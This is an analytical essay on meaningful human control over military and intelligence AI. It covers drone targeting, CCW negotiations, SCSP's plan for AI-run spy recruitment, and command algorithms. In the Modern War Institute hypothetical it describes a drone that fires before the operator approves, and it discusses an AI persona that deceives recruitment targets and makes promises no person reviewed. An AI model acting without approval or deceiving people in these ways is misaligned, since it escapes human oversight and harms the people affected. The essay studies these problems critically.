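# Meaningful Human Control in Military and Intelligence AI: Approval Steps or Human Authorship of Purpose

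## Two views of what human control requires

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system's acts to be responsible for them. Diplomats and campaigners first debated it over autonomous weapons, and the debate now extends to software that sifts intelligence, ranks targets or proposes plans to commanders. Governments broadly agree that people must keep some control, but they agree much less about what people must do to have it. On one view, an authorised person must approve or veto each important act. On another, people must also set the purpose of the act, understand what it means and own the reasons for it.

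A drone strike shows how the two views differ. The US programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE) aimed to let one person supervise a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. In *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) describes how a search-and-destroy mission would run. An officer draws a box around an area and sends the drones to search it. When they find a likely target, they send the officer a recommended classification to confirm. The system then requests authority to fire. Davidovic counts three points at which a person exerts control: drawing the box, confirming the target and approving the plan of attack.

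Suppose the officer says yes each time and the drones destroy a truck. The officer controlled where the drones looked and whether that truck survived, since a refusal would have saved it. Other parts of the process were outside the officer's control. Engineers chose how the software would learn to tell an army truck from a farmer's. The software may have passed over other objects in the box without showing them to the officer. Someone higher up, perhaps weeks before, decided that trucks in this district were worth destroying. People who think approval is enough will say the officer controlled the strike. Their opponents will want to know what the engineers chose and why trucks were targeted.

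### Systems, teams and loops

Until the moment of firing, CODE works as a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Without the officer's two confirmations, the same drones would be an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Davidovic's example is the Israeli Harpy, which loiters over an area that its users choose before launch and attacks the radars it detects there. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, and many armed drones are not autonomous, because a distant operator decides on the targets.

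Military writers usually sort these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each act. A person on the loop can stop acts under way. A person out of the loop does neither once the system is running. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports related labels from the scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini: "denied autonomy", where a person controls every critical event; "supervised autonomy", where people monitor throughout and intervene when needed; and "boxed autonomy", where a person confines the system to an operational box. These labels describe a system's settings better than the system itself. CODE, for example, combines an operational box with two approvals, and the commander of a ship with the Aegis defence system can choose among four levels of autonomy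 and assign different levels to different threats.

An approval step is a point in a process where the system must wait for an authorised person to say yes or no. A system that asks for permission but can act before it gets an answer has no approval step. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes such a system in an article for the Modern War Institute. In her hypothetical, an AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks the operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

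Human–machine teaming, a wider term, means dividing a task between people and AI systems that depend on each other to complete it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, has built plans for espionage and military command around it. The writer Paul Scharre called such teams "centaurs", after the creature with a man's head and a horse's body. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* disputes the implication that the human will lead. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, expresses a similar worry less starkly, arguing that AI does not replace personnel but that people and machines come to share, in varying proportions, the ability to make choices and act.

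### Where the phrase came from

The term "meaningful human control" began in a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had been less categorical. It described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and added that letting the drone fire on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 compared the minister's promise with the doctrine and called for a firmer commitment to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

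Article 36 named three requirements and allowed that there might be more. First, operators and planners need information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group also argued that setting a mission's parameters is not sufficient, because somebody does that even for a fully autonomous weapon. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

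Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked states at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Members of the CCW, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on an answer. One cause is that, as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people stopped specifying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that people who drop the words "over individual attacks" might mean control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions, or still over attacks. A government can accept a requirement for one of these kinds of control and reject a requirement for another.

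Timing is a second cause. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records a consultation at which Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target, while Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of attack, "not long before". The chair's wording was by then "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term. The American objection has some force: international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, contains no such standard, and states read the words differently, so agreement on a phrase could conceal disagreement about the duty. (The Pentagon's own directive 3000.09 speaks of "appropriate" human judgement, which is hardly more exact.)

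States came closest to agreement in September 2026, when the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but the final version drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is a large omission, because it is hard to see how a person controls a weapon by approving its use without being able to foresee what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called testing and adequate predictability essential to making control meaningful. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not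 require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Approval and authorship

Requiring human approval gives a person the chance to veto a wrongful attack before it happens. It also leaves a record of who approved an attack and when. Davidovic reports that supporters of CODE-style control value it both for preventing accidents and for identifying whom to hold responsible.

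Approval also fits how armies work. Hardly any officers choose the aims of a war, and a lieutenant who calls in artillery relies on orders, maps and reports that other people made. If control required every decider to be the author of the purpose, most lawful attacks in history would have lacked it. On the approval view, the chain of command supplies the aims, and the decider judges whether this attack should go ahead on this information. The group Article 36 offered a deeper reason for wanting a person to make that judgement. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and deciding when harm is excessive takes moral judgement because no formula can settle it. The rule also draws its authority, on the group's account, from people who choose to comply when they could do otherwise, as someone with a real veto can.

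Authorship of purpose is a different condition, under which people set an action's aim, reasons and limits, and can revise them as circumstances change. Some use the term "moral co-authorship" for the view that human control requires this and not only approval. On this view, a machine may still shape much of the action. The view starts from the premise that an approver answers a question that someone or something else has framed.

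Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, compares the military officer who gives final approval to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen in the area and that the suspect has the same type of gun the killer used, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. She files the charge. Her approval was necessary, but the police officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. Davidovic concludes from cases like this that, at a minimum, the process and content of human judgement must help explain why the outcome occurred. A military officer who reasons carefully about data selected by an AI agent would still fall short of this standard.

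Developers' testing gives another reason to doubt how much the approval is the officer's own. Developers test these systems with trained operators, and when an operator wrongly distrusts a correct recommendation, the developers change the training or the display. In a hypothetical example from Davidovic, testing staff balk whenever a legitimate target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading information, and the staff begin to agree with the software. This improves accuracy, but it also means that the developers have partly shaped the operator's approval.

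The prosecutor comparison has limits. Staff officers have always filtered what commanders see, and few people conclude that commanders control nothing. With software, though, the explanation may no longer lead back to a person like the police officer who left out the alibi. The example also depends on missing evidence, so it is less relevant to an officer who has complete information and time to question it. Davidovic also only partly supports the authorship view. Where human judgement cannot be effective, the 2026 paper recommends relying on it less and putting more into testing, guardrails and new methods of oversight.

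Human approval and human authorship of purpose can each exist without the other. An officer who approves targets from a list compiled by software, in a campaign whose purpose nobody has explained, has a veto but no authorship. Users of a Harpy have nearly the reverse, because they choose the area, the kind of target and the purpose but approve no individual strike. In 2022 Davidovic was not persuaded that the lack of individual approval makes a significant moral difference, provided the evidence behind the definition of the targets is as good as the evidence for a single target would be. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, likewise argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time. Article 36 rejects that position, and a believer in moral co-authorship can reject it too, since that view calls for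 authorship as well as approval.

The CCW negotiators touched on authorship in their draft paragraph on human control, which included an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to retain this assurance. Such a rule would protect limits that people have set, but would not require them to understand the reasons for those limits.

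### Three questions about control

Much of the argument conflates three questions: whether human control prevents errors, whether it satisfies the law, and whether it makes someone morally responsible. Answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others.

Only testing can answer the question about errors. Davidovic suggests that a person in the loop may make the results worse for ship defences that react at superhuman speed, and for hundreds of drones that share data and change course together. If so, safety is no reason to keep the approval step, though there may be other reasons.

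The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, as Trabucco notes. Britain conceded this at the consultation that Varella records, but maintained that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about a weapon's use and control its effects. Human Rights Watch argued there from the rule of proportionality that, because harm and advantage shift quickly, the user must weigh them at the time of the specific attack. This argument supports requiring a well-informed approval and does not depend on who chose the aim of the campaign.

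Moral responsibility is harder to assign, because an officer given five seconds and a bare recommendation may be formally accountable and still not deserve blame for a mistake that nobody in that position could have caught. If no one else can fairly bear responsibility for the harm either, there is a responsibility gap, which philosophers have developed theories of control to close. Trabucco objects to Article 36's accountability requirement because it matters only after an attack and has no effect on the system's behaviour. This objection is good if the purpose of control is to prevent errors, but not if it is to ensure that someone can rightly answer for the deaths.

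*Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can exert control over military AI in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. As the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) summarises it, the taxonomy separates the purposes of human engagement (why a policy wants people involved), its types (what kind of involvement the policy seeks) and its targets (what exactly the policy governs, not military targets). The purposes in Davidovic's 2026 paper include safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. The types include control, judgement, deliberation and the preservation of human intent or values.

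These distinctions divide "control" over the truck strike into several jobs, most of which belong to people other than the officer. Developers set the limits of the software's behaviour long before the mission. If the purpose of control is safety, their work and the testing that follows may matter more than anything the officer does. A campaign planner decides whether to send such drones into this district at all, a choice that matters far more near a town than in an empty desert. The officer deliberates, for seconds or minutes, over one truck. If the purpose of control is dignity, on the view that no machine should settle a person's death, a human must make the decision at that last moment. If the purpose is to preserve intent, the planner and whoever wrote the order matter more, and the officer's job is to notice when destroying the truck would no longer serve the order. This division of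 labour is a problem for the authorship view, because the minister, the planner and the officer may each hold only part of the strike's purpose.

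## The SCSP plan for human–machine teams in espionage and command

SCSP is a bipartisan nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia, that recommends ways to keep the United States competitive as AI and other new technologies change its security, economy and society. In its work on human–machine teams, SCSP assumes that China and other rivals will adopt these tools whatever Washington does. In January 2024 it produced a guide to the subject with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops held simultaneously in London and Washington.

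Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, separate two terms that people often use interchangeably. Human–machine collaboration improves cognitive tasks, above all decision-making, while human–machine teaming carries out a wider range of complex tasks in physical space. They define a team as having a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. For example, operators who send a drone into contested airspace constrain it with rules of engagement, and the drone's own classification of targets changes what the operators do next. A gun and its crew are not a team in this sense, because artillery produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must take into account.

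The feedback matters for control because it means the machine partly shapes an officer's approval. Kaushal and colleagues do not treat this as a problem. They advise armed forces to find the bottlenecks in their operations, delegate as much as possible to machines and assign people to work at the limits of what machines can do. They think people are generally better at creative exploration and context-dependent tasks, and machines at tasks that require volume, speed, precision and repetition. They say teaming is not full autonomy, in which people do nothing after design and launch, but they expect it to be a step towards more autonomy.

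### What the AI would do and what the officer would keep

In September 2025 SCSP applied the idea to spying in *The Digital Case Officer*, which considers how AI will change human espionage within one to three years. A case officer is an intelligence officer who recruits and directs human sources. The paper does not cover intelligence analysis, which SCSP has written about separately with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Its expert contributors included former CIA officers, lawyers and two people from the AI company Anthropic.

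SCSP argues that surveillance has made it harder for intelligence officers to meet sources secretly. Officers used to take long, winding routes to check whether they were being followed. Cameras now record the whole route, and switching off a phone for the afternoon can itself arouse suspicion. Yet SCSP holds that the United States still needs human sources, because technical collection shows what a rival does, but only people can reliably reveal what it intends. Some secrets are also stored on computers with no internet connection or shared only in person. AI would let an intelligence service approach potential sources remotely and in far greater numbers.

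SCSP would use AI at every stage of recruiting and running a spy. To find candidates, the AI would search social media, professional forums, leaked data and the dark web, and score people by suitability, access and motivation, criteria officers already use. It would then build a psychological profile of each candidate, covering money troubles, grievances and political leanings. During development, the espionage term for cultivating someone before asking for secrets, the AI would use an invented persona to hold long conversations tailored to the target. It would then frame the pitch around the target's grievances, using whistleblowers' accounts or historical precedents to give the request moral weight. Once the person had agreed to spy, the AI would give security advice, watch for signs of stress, match payments to output and check the spy's reports against what headquarters knows.

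The officer would still build deep trust, judge character and manage the psychological weight of the relationship, which SCSP considers human work. Much of the job would become managerial. One officer could oversee dozens of AI-run cultivations at once and deal personally with the most valuable sources.

SCSP's plan is unclear about whether building trust with a target is the AI's job or the officer's. SCSP writes that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray a country. It also writes that an AI could make friendly small talk with a target for months, "until trust is established". The second passage is not a recommendation, because it comes from a survey of what would be possible if technology were the only limit. But the executive summary also describes the AI building rapport and trust through long conversations, without that qualification.

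### The requirement for human control

SCSP accepts that such a system might do things an ethical officer would refuse to do. It might calculate that exploiting a target's personal tragedy is the most efficient way to recruit them, or it might pretend to be in love. If a foreign government executes a source an AI recruited, it is unclear whether the programmer, the supervising officer or the agency's director should answer for the death.

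SCSP proposes meaningful human control as the remedy, a phrase it takes from the debate over autonomous weapons. At "every critical juncture of an operation", a human officer "must be in the loop, accountable, and able to exercise final judgment". The junctures that matter most are "the final decision to recruit, the tasking of an asset" (a source), and any action that poses significant risk. The executive summary is weaker. It requires an accountable human who can exercise final judgment but doesn't mention being in the loop, so it would allow a supervisor who could step in but seldom did, which the full text would not.

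SCSP says that a human must, at a minimum, be responsible for the final selection of a person to target, the formal decision to recruit, the assignment of high-risk tasks to a source, and any action with significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk. A senior officer and a counterintelligence specialist would both sign off on each recruitment. Before that sign-off, the AI may engage potential sources autonomously.

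Almost all of this is approval, and SCSP compares it to the current practice of junior officers getting permission from senior ones before launching an operation. A footnote defining meaningful human control adds two requirements. The system must respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and deploy it, and at least one person behind its actions must know what it can do and that they are answerable for it. An officer could sign every form on SCSP's list and still not meet this definition, for instance if they did not know how the system had chosen its targets.

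### One recruitment, step by step

SCSP opens its report with a story, written by a language model, about a day in 2028. A case officer starts work by reviewing output from MARA, an AI targeting system. MARA has flagged ALMOND, the codename for a mid-career researcher in a foreign ministry. The evidence is circumstantial: anonymous posts that question the ethics of national research policy, travel close to known liaison sites, and signs of social withdrawal and frustration at work. MARA gives ALMOND a high score and proposes an approach.

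The officer authorises contact. MARA uses an anonymous persona to start chatting with ALMOND on a technical message board, as a colleague would, without revealing why. After about a week, ALMOND agrees to keep talking and volunteers a secure way to do it. The officer takes over only at this point, with the full transcript and an analysis of ALMOND's mood. The officer meets ALMOND in person, posing as a visiting corporate recruiter. MARA has helped design the officer's lecture and, during the meeting, sends behavioural prompts to a device the officer wears. It then drafts the contact report, which the officer revises and approves.

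MARA also suggests looking into one of ALMOND's colleagues. The officer allows some profiling but puts off contact. When ALMOND's device briefly connects to a network node with a history of cyber-espionage, MARA recommends a delay, and the officer agrees. By evening MARA has found signs that a hostile AI may be operating in ALMOND's online presence, and the officer authorises a disinformation measure to hide the purpose of the operation.

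The officer has real power at each of these points but never refuses a recommendation from MARA. The story ends before the decision to recruit, the decision that SCSP's rule protects most. Fiction is not evidence of how officers would behave, but SCSP chose this story to illustrate its idea.

### What months of conversation settle

Suppose the chat lasts six months instead of a week, as SCSP thinks the technology could allow, and the officer must now approve or reject ALMOND's recruitment.

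A human approved the choice of ALMOND, but only from the candidates that MARA ranked and put forward. Perhaps nobody considered a researcher down the corridor who scored slightly lower. Six months later, ALMOND has been answering, which is another reason to prefer ALMOND.

The AI may also have made promises to the target before an officer approves the recruitment. SCSP imagines it hinting at lucrative rewards to a target who seems greedy, and in SCSP's sample log entry it reassures a hesitant man about payment. Under the professional norms in SCSP's appendix, a service should honour its promises to sources, such as money or asylum, and never promise what it cannot deliver. An officer who approves the recruitment therefore takes on commitments that no person considered when the AI made them.

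ALMOND's trust is harder for the officer who takes over to inherit, because ALMOND trusts a persona with an invented career and anecdotes. The persona sounded sympathetic at the right moments because software was tracking ALMOND's mood. SCSP warns that a source who discovered the machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating, but it does not recommend telling the source. The officer therefore has to keep up the fiction or endanger the operation by ending it.

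The danger to ALMOND begins with the first indiscreet reply. By the time an officer refuses to approve the recruitment, ALMOND may already have told a stranger things that a security service would punish. The officer can still stop the recruitment, which may spare ALMOND much worse, but can't undo that exposure.

There are two good arguments for SCSP's scheme. The log would record every message, whereas a senior officer today approves an operation largely on what a junior reports. And a promise of asylum or a declaration of love surely carries significant moral risk, so a human should have to answer for it at the time and not months later. But the scheme depends on someone noticing which messages need approval. SCSP wants the operator's console to alert the officer when the AI detects one, so outside the fixed checkpoints the software would determine when a person gets to decide. The officer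 could read everything instead, but forty conversations in an eight-hour day would leave twelve minutes for each. SCSP also wants the AI to log a short rationale with each message. This would speed up the reading, but the model would write the rationale too, and SCSP concedes that full explainability may remain elusive.

SCSP compares an autonomous version of the system to a self-driving car. A person sets the destination, such as a source with access to certain information, and the system finds its own route. Passengers rarely care which streets a car took, but in espionage the route consists of things said to a person, and most of the moral questions arise there. Someone who sets only the destination therefore has little authorship of the operation.

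Some of SCSP's recommendations would strengthen human control. The CIA's director would issue rules on approved uses, which could forbid the AI to recruit Americans or allied officials without higher authorisation, and government lawyers would review its deceptive tactics beforehand. People would then have decided in advance which kinds of lie the AI may tell, but only someone who knows the case can decide why a particular operation justifies the risk to a particular source.

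### Mulligan and other responses

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, the former CIA case officer Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human espionage more valuable, contrary to those who think technology threatens it. His first reason is economic. AI will make good technical collection so cheap that it no longer gives any country much of an advantage, and intelligence that only human sources can supply will matter more. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. Gamblers with statistical models made fortunes from the 1980s on, but once every serious gambler had such models, the advantage returned to people with a feel for the horses.

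Disinformation is another reason to need human sources. A state could hide each genuine phone call among ten convincing fakes, and an eavesdropper would be unable to tell which were real without a source who knew which calls had taken place. Finally, fakes make electronic messages less trustworthy. A dead drop, in which one person leaves material at a secret spot for another to collect, transfers information securely and, as Mulligan told Defense One (2026), verifies that it came from a specific human source.

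Mulligan and SCSP largely agree on the value of human sources, but this leaves open who should control the machines. Mulligan is, if anything, more relaxed than SCSP about machine persuasion, and notes that leading models already rival people at it in specific, bounded settings. Officers could use a language model to prepare for meetings, and an AI could handle first contact with walk-ins, people who turn up unasked and offer secrets. Most walk-ins are fabricators, disturbed or bait from a hostile service, but a few become the best sources a service has. The walk-in proposal shares a weakness with MARA's ranking, because officers might never learn of a mistaken rejection. They would meet the people the AI let through, while staff from outside intelligence turned away the rest.

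One of Mulligan's arguments does count against the plan for a digital case officer. Mulligan treats any message as the sum of a part that tracks the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and the listener cannot separate the two. As messages tailored to the individual become more common and more effective, the rational response is to discount whatever does not arrive in person. ALMOND can reason this way as well as any intelligence officer. If people in sensitive jobs learn to distrust friendly strangers online, months of AI conversation will build less trust than SCSP hopes, and more will depend on the officer who meets them in person.

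Other published responses to the SCSP report are few and mostly friendly. AASSDN's *IA et espionnage* (2026), from a French association of intelligence veterans, finds the report very interesting and welcomes its calls for vigilance. One reader of SCSP's *The Algorithmic Edge*, a review of the organisation's year, commented that hostile states already use AI companions to gather intelligence and that nobody has written binding rules on accountability. Neither SCSP nor any of these responses mentions moral co-authorship.

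The nearest thing to it is *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief in which a former CIA deputy director discusses a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. The former official writes that AI can find patterns and speed up analysis, but it "cannot decide what matters", weigh moral trade-offs or take responsibility for consequences. As the CIA's own tools became more powerful, it became more tempting to treat their output as authority. The commentary does not discuss SCSP's plan, but someone who takes this view should want the officer in charge of MARA to do more than sign off.

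### Command algorithms

In war, a commander may lose contact with the people who must act, and they may have no time to ask permission. *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) proposes a way for the commander's wishes to reach them even then. Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote the paper for an SCSP defence panel in December 2024. According to a notice on the cover, the views are his own and not necessarily SCSP's.

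The proposal builds on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates to choose the means. Hinote argues that the major weakness of mission command has been poor communication. The commander's intent, a statement of the purpose and desired result, usually comes in a standard five-paragraph order. Such an order is too general to answer many of the questions that arise in the confusion of combat, and subordinates are not always able or willing to ask what it means.

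Hinote would therefore add "command algorithms". Before a war, a commander and staff would train them through thousands of simulations and adjust them as they came to understand the problem better. When fighting began, subordinate headquarters would receive copies that could rank targets, match weapons to them and suggest changes of plan, even if the headquarters could not reach the commander. Hinote describes these algorithms as an extension of the commander, and expects them to reflect what the commander wants far better than a written order does.

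Hinote also offers ten hypotheses about who should decide what, and expects some of them to prove wrong.

| Who decides | Decisions in Hinote's list |
|---|---|
| Human | Going to war; engaging with lethal force in general, including the rules on place, mission, time and targets; disengaging before the set time; recognising that an algorithm is misbehaving |
| Machine, with a human veto | Identifying targets; matching targets with weapons and other effects |
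| Machine | Recognising that the parameters have changed; suggesting new actions, including new strategies and tactics |
| Human and machine together | Selecting a strategy or tactic; adopting a suggested change |

The list does not require the system to wait for human approval before it attacks a particular target. Hinote thinks people have a more important job than approving or stopping single decisions. They should be "inside the loop", watching for departures from the commander's intent and adjusting the algorithms while the algorithms continue to fight. Hinote advises against simply switching the algorithms off, because returning to human-only command would slow the unit and leave it worse off. MARA's officer, by contrast, can take over a conversation with one click.

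Hinote works through a defence of Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. The president decides on war and sets objectives and limits. The defence secretary's staff enter these into algorithms that allocate forces, and a task force sends its own algorithms to command posts at hidden sites in the region. Each level is prone to different errors. Algorithms send units to bases that cyberattacks have disabled, or spread scarce forces over many objectives instead of concentrating them on a few. Staff who know the operation's purpose could catch such mistakes. When two command posts each believe they are in charge, software makes the first correction. A unit's algorithm automatically rejects their competing requests for fire, which alerts both posts to the confusion.

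Catching a deviation may be harder than the example suggests. Hinote expects algorithms to find novel strategies, as AlphaGo did in Go, and accepts that people will sometimes be unable to follow how a machine reached its recommendation. From a hidden command post, an effective new tactic and a malfunction could look the same. A subordinate could tell them apart only by knowing what the commander wanted, and why, from some source other than the algorithm. Hinote recognizes this need and asks subordinates to understand intent in much finer detail than they do now. But if a written order conveys too little and the subordinate suspects the algorithm, that understanding must come mostly from time spent with the commander before the war. This will be hard to achieve in a long war, which will scatter and replace officers.

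Hinote's paper relies much less on human approval than SCSP's report does, and much more on human authorship. People choose the war's objectives, write the rules of engagement and train the algorithms. It is one of several proposals for setting a commander's purpose in advance, and it is unusually demanding because commanders are expected to take part in the training themselves.

Even so, the SCSP plan gives the machine part of the power to revise a purpose, and authorship requires that power. In Hinote's list, the machine decides whether circumstances have changed and what to suggest in response. People and the machine share the decision to adopt the suggestion, but Hinote does not explain who prevails if they disagree. Hinote also expects commanders, staff and algorithms to train each other, so after enough simulations some of what the commander wants may have begun as an algorithm's proposal.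 This is no more a loss of control than taking an idea from a staff officer, unless the commander can no longer give any reason for a plan except that it won in simulation.

### Machines that direct people

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke published *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* in 2023, before any of these texts, but their argument is relevant to both plans. They expect many teams to be "minotaurs", in which a machine directs and people do the physical work, because AI has improved at ranking targets and setting priorities faster than robots have improved at crossing mud or loading guns. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software decides where to store each product to save time later and tells workers what to fetch and from where, and the workers could not find the goods without it.

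This can happen in an army without anyone transferring formal authority. People tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, and a machine that draws on many sensors may well have more information than the soldier it advises. Sparrow and Henschke argue that once the machine performs well enough, a soldier who overrides it puts comrades at risk, and its advice has something like the force of an order.

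ALMOND's officer is partly in this position. The officer goes to the meeting because MARA cannot, gives a lecture that MARA helped to design and receives prompts from MARA throughout. Sparrow and Henschke point out that whether the machine is in charge of such a team depends on where one draws the boundary. MARA may lead during the meeting, but the officer leads the operation as a whole, having authorised the contact and kept the power to end it. Similarly, Hinote's missile crews might drive wherever an algorithm sends them, but in a war whose aims the president chose.

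Sparrow and Henschke find the prospect troubling. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect, or give them reasons as one person gives reasons to another. But human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for purposes the soldiers did not choose, and soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke also grant that the military case is very strong, since such teams may win battles and save lives on their own side. The appeal to consent is much weaker in espionage, because ALMOND has not enlisted and, for at least the first week, does not know that the friendly colleague on the message board is a machine.

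## What law and military policy require of the human decision

The law of armed conflict gives duties to the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever equipment they use, but it does not mention an approval step. The fullest list of these duties is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that most states have joined. The United States has not joined, but *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual for similar rules on proportionality and feasible precautions.

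### Duties in attack

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may weigh only a concrete and direct military advantage against civilian harm. Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

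Before the drones destroyed the truck, someone had to check that it was an army truck, weigh the danger to people nearby against the military advantage of destroying it, and consider whether a smaller warhead or a ten-minute delay would spare those people. Several people may share this work, and an officer may rely on what competent staff report. But an officer who does none of it, and has no good reason to think that others have, does not meet these duties by approving the strike. The law does not require separate approval for each shot. An artillery commander who has checked a hillside properly may order a hundred shells onto it.

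"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an officer with five seconds is required to check less than an officer with two days. Planners' duties limit this excuse, because designing a process that leaves five seconds for each target is itself a choice of method of attack.

Investigators judge these decisions by what was reasonable given the information available at the time. After a US strike hit an Iranian school in February 2026, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said investigators would have to determine whether the commander could reasonably rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Lyngaas adds in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI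 in making them.

Proportionality requires some knowledge of an attack's purpose, because nobody can weigh harm to bystanders against a military advantage without some idea of what the advantage is. Suppose a truck is a target because it will carry shells across a bridge tonight, and the bridge has just collapsed. An officer who knows only that the truck is on a list can't see that the reason for the attack has gone. But the officer need not know everything. When Britain and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that the advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, so a planner may know most of what it is. The rules also deliberately don't depend on the purpose of the war. They bind aggressor and defender alike, and a soldier who thinks the war unjust can comply with all of them.

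Some scholars find a stronger requirement in these rules. Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli quotes, argues that the law presupposes human fighters because it requires them to deliberate about the deaths an attack may cause and appeals to their compassion. If he is right, software could not fulfill this duty even if it estimated harm better than any officer. His argument does not settle when the deliberation must happen, so a commander can deliberate before launching a weapon, provided that what the commander considered is still true when the weapon strikes.

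### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that remains open to interpretation. Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if its operator uses it without thinking. A separate provision covers the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that they must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

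Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, writes in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite it as if it did. The drafters left that phrase out on purpose. They wanted an informed human decision before the use of force, but not necessarily a decision about each target.

Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode if more missiles arrive than a person can track. In that case, the commander exercises judgement by authorising the gun's use, and the operator by deciding to switch modes. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to look for a target after launch, when nobody can overrule it. He thinks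 the human decision is the same as with today's radar-guided missiles, and only the seeker is more advanced. This is persuasive for a missile that flies briefly through a sky full of enemy aircraft, but less so for a weapon that searches for hours, because the facts behind the commander's decision may change while it flies.

The directive requires all these weapons to pass hardware and software checks and realistic testing. Some autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The officials check, among other things, whether forces can use the weapon lawfully. These extra reviews don't cover non-lethal systems, systems that defend ships and bases, or research and prototyping. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15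 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Much of the software used in targeting falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN compiles data from various sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs targets with weapons. Together they do much of the target selection, but the directive covers none of them. They would probably also be exempt from the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

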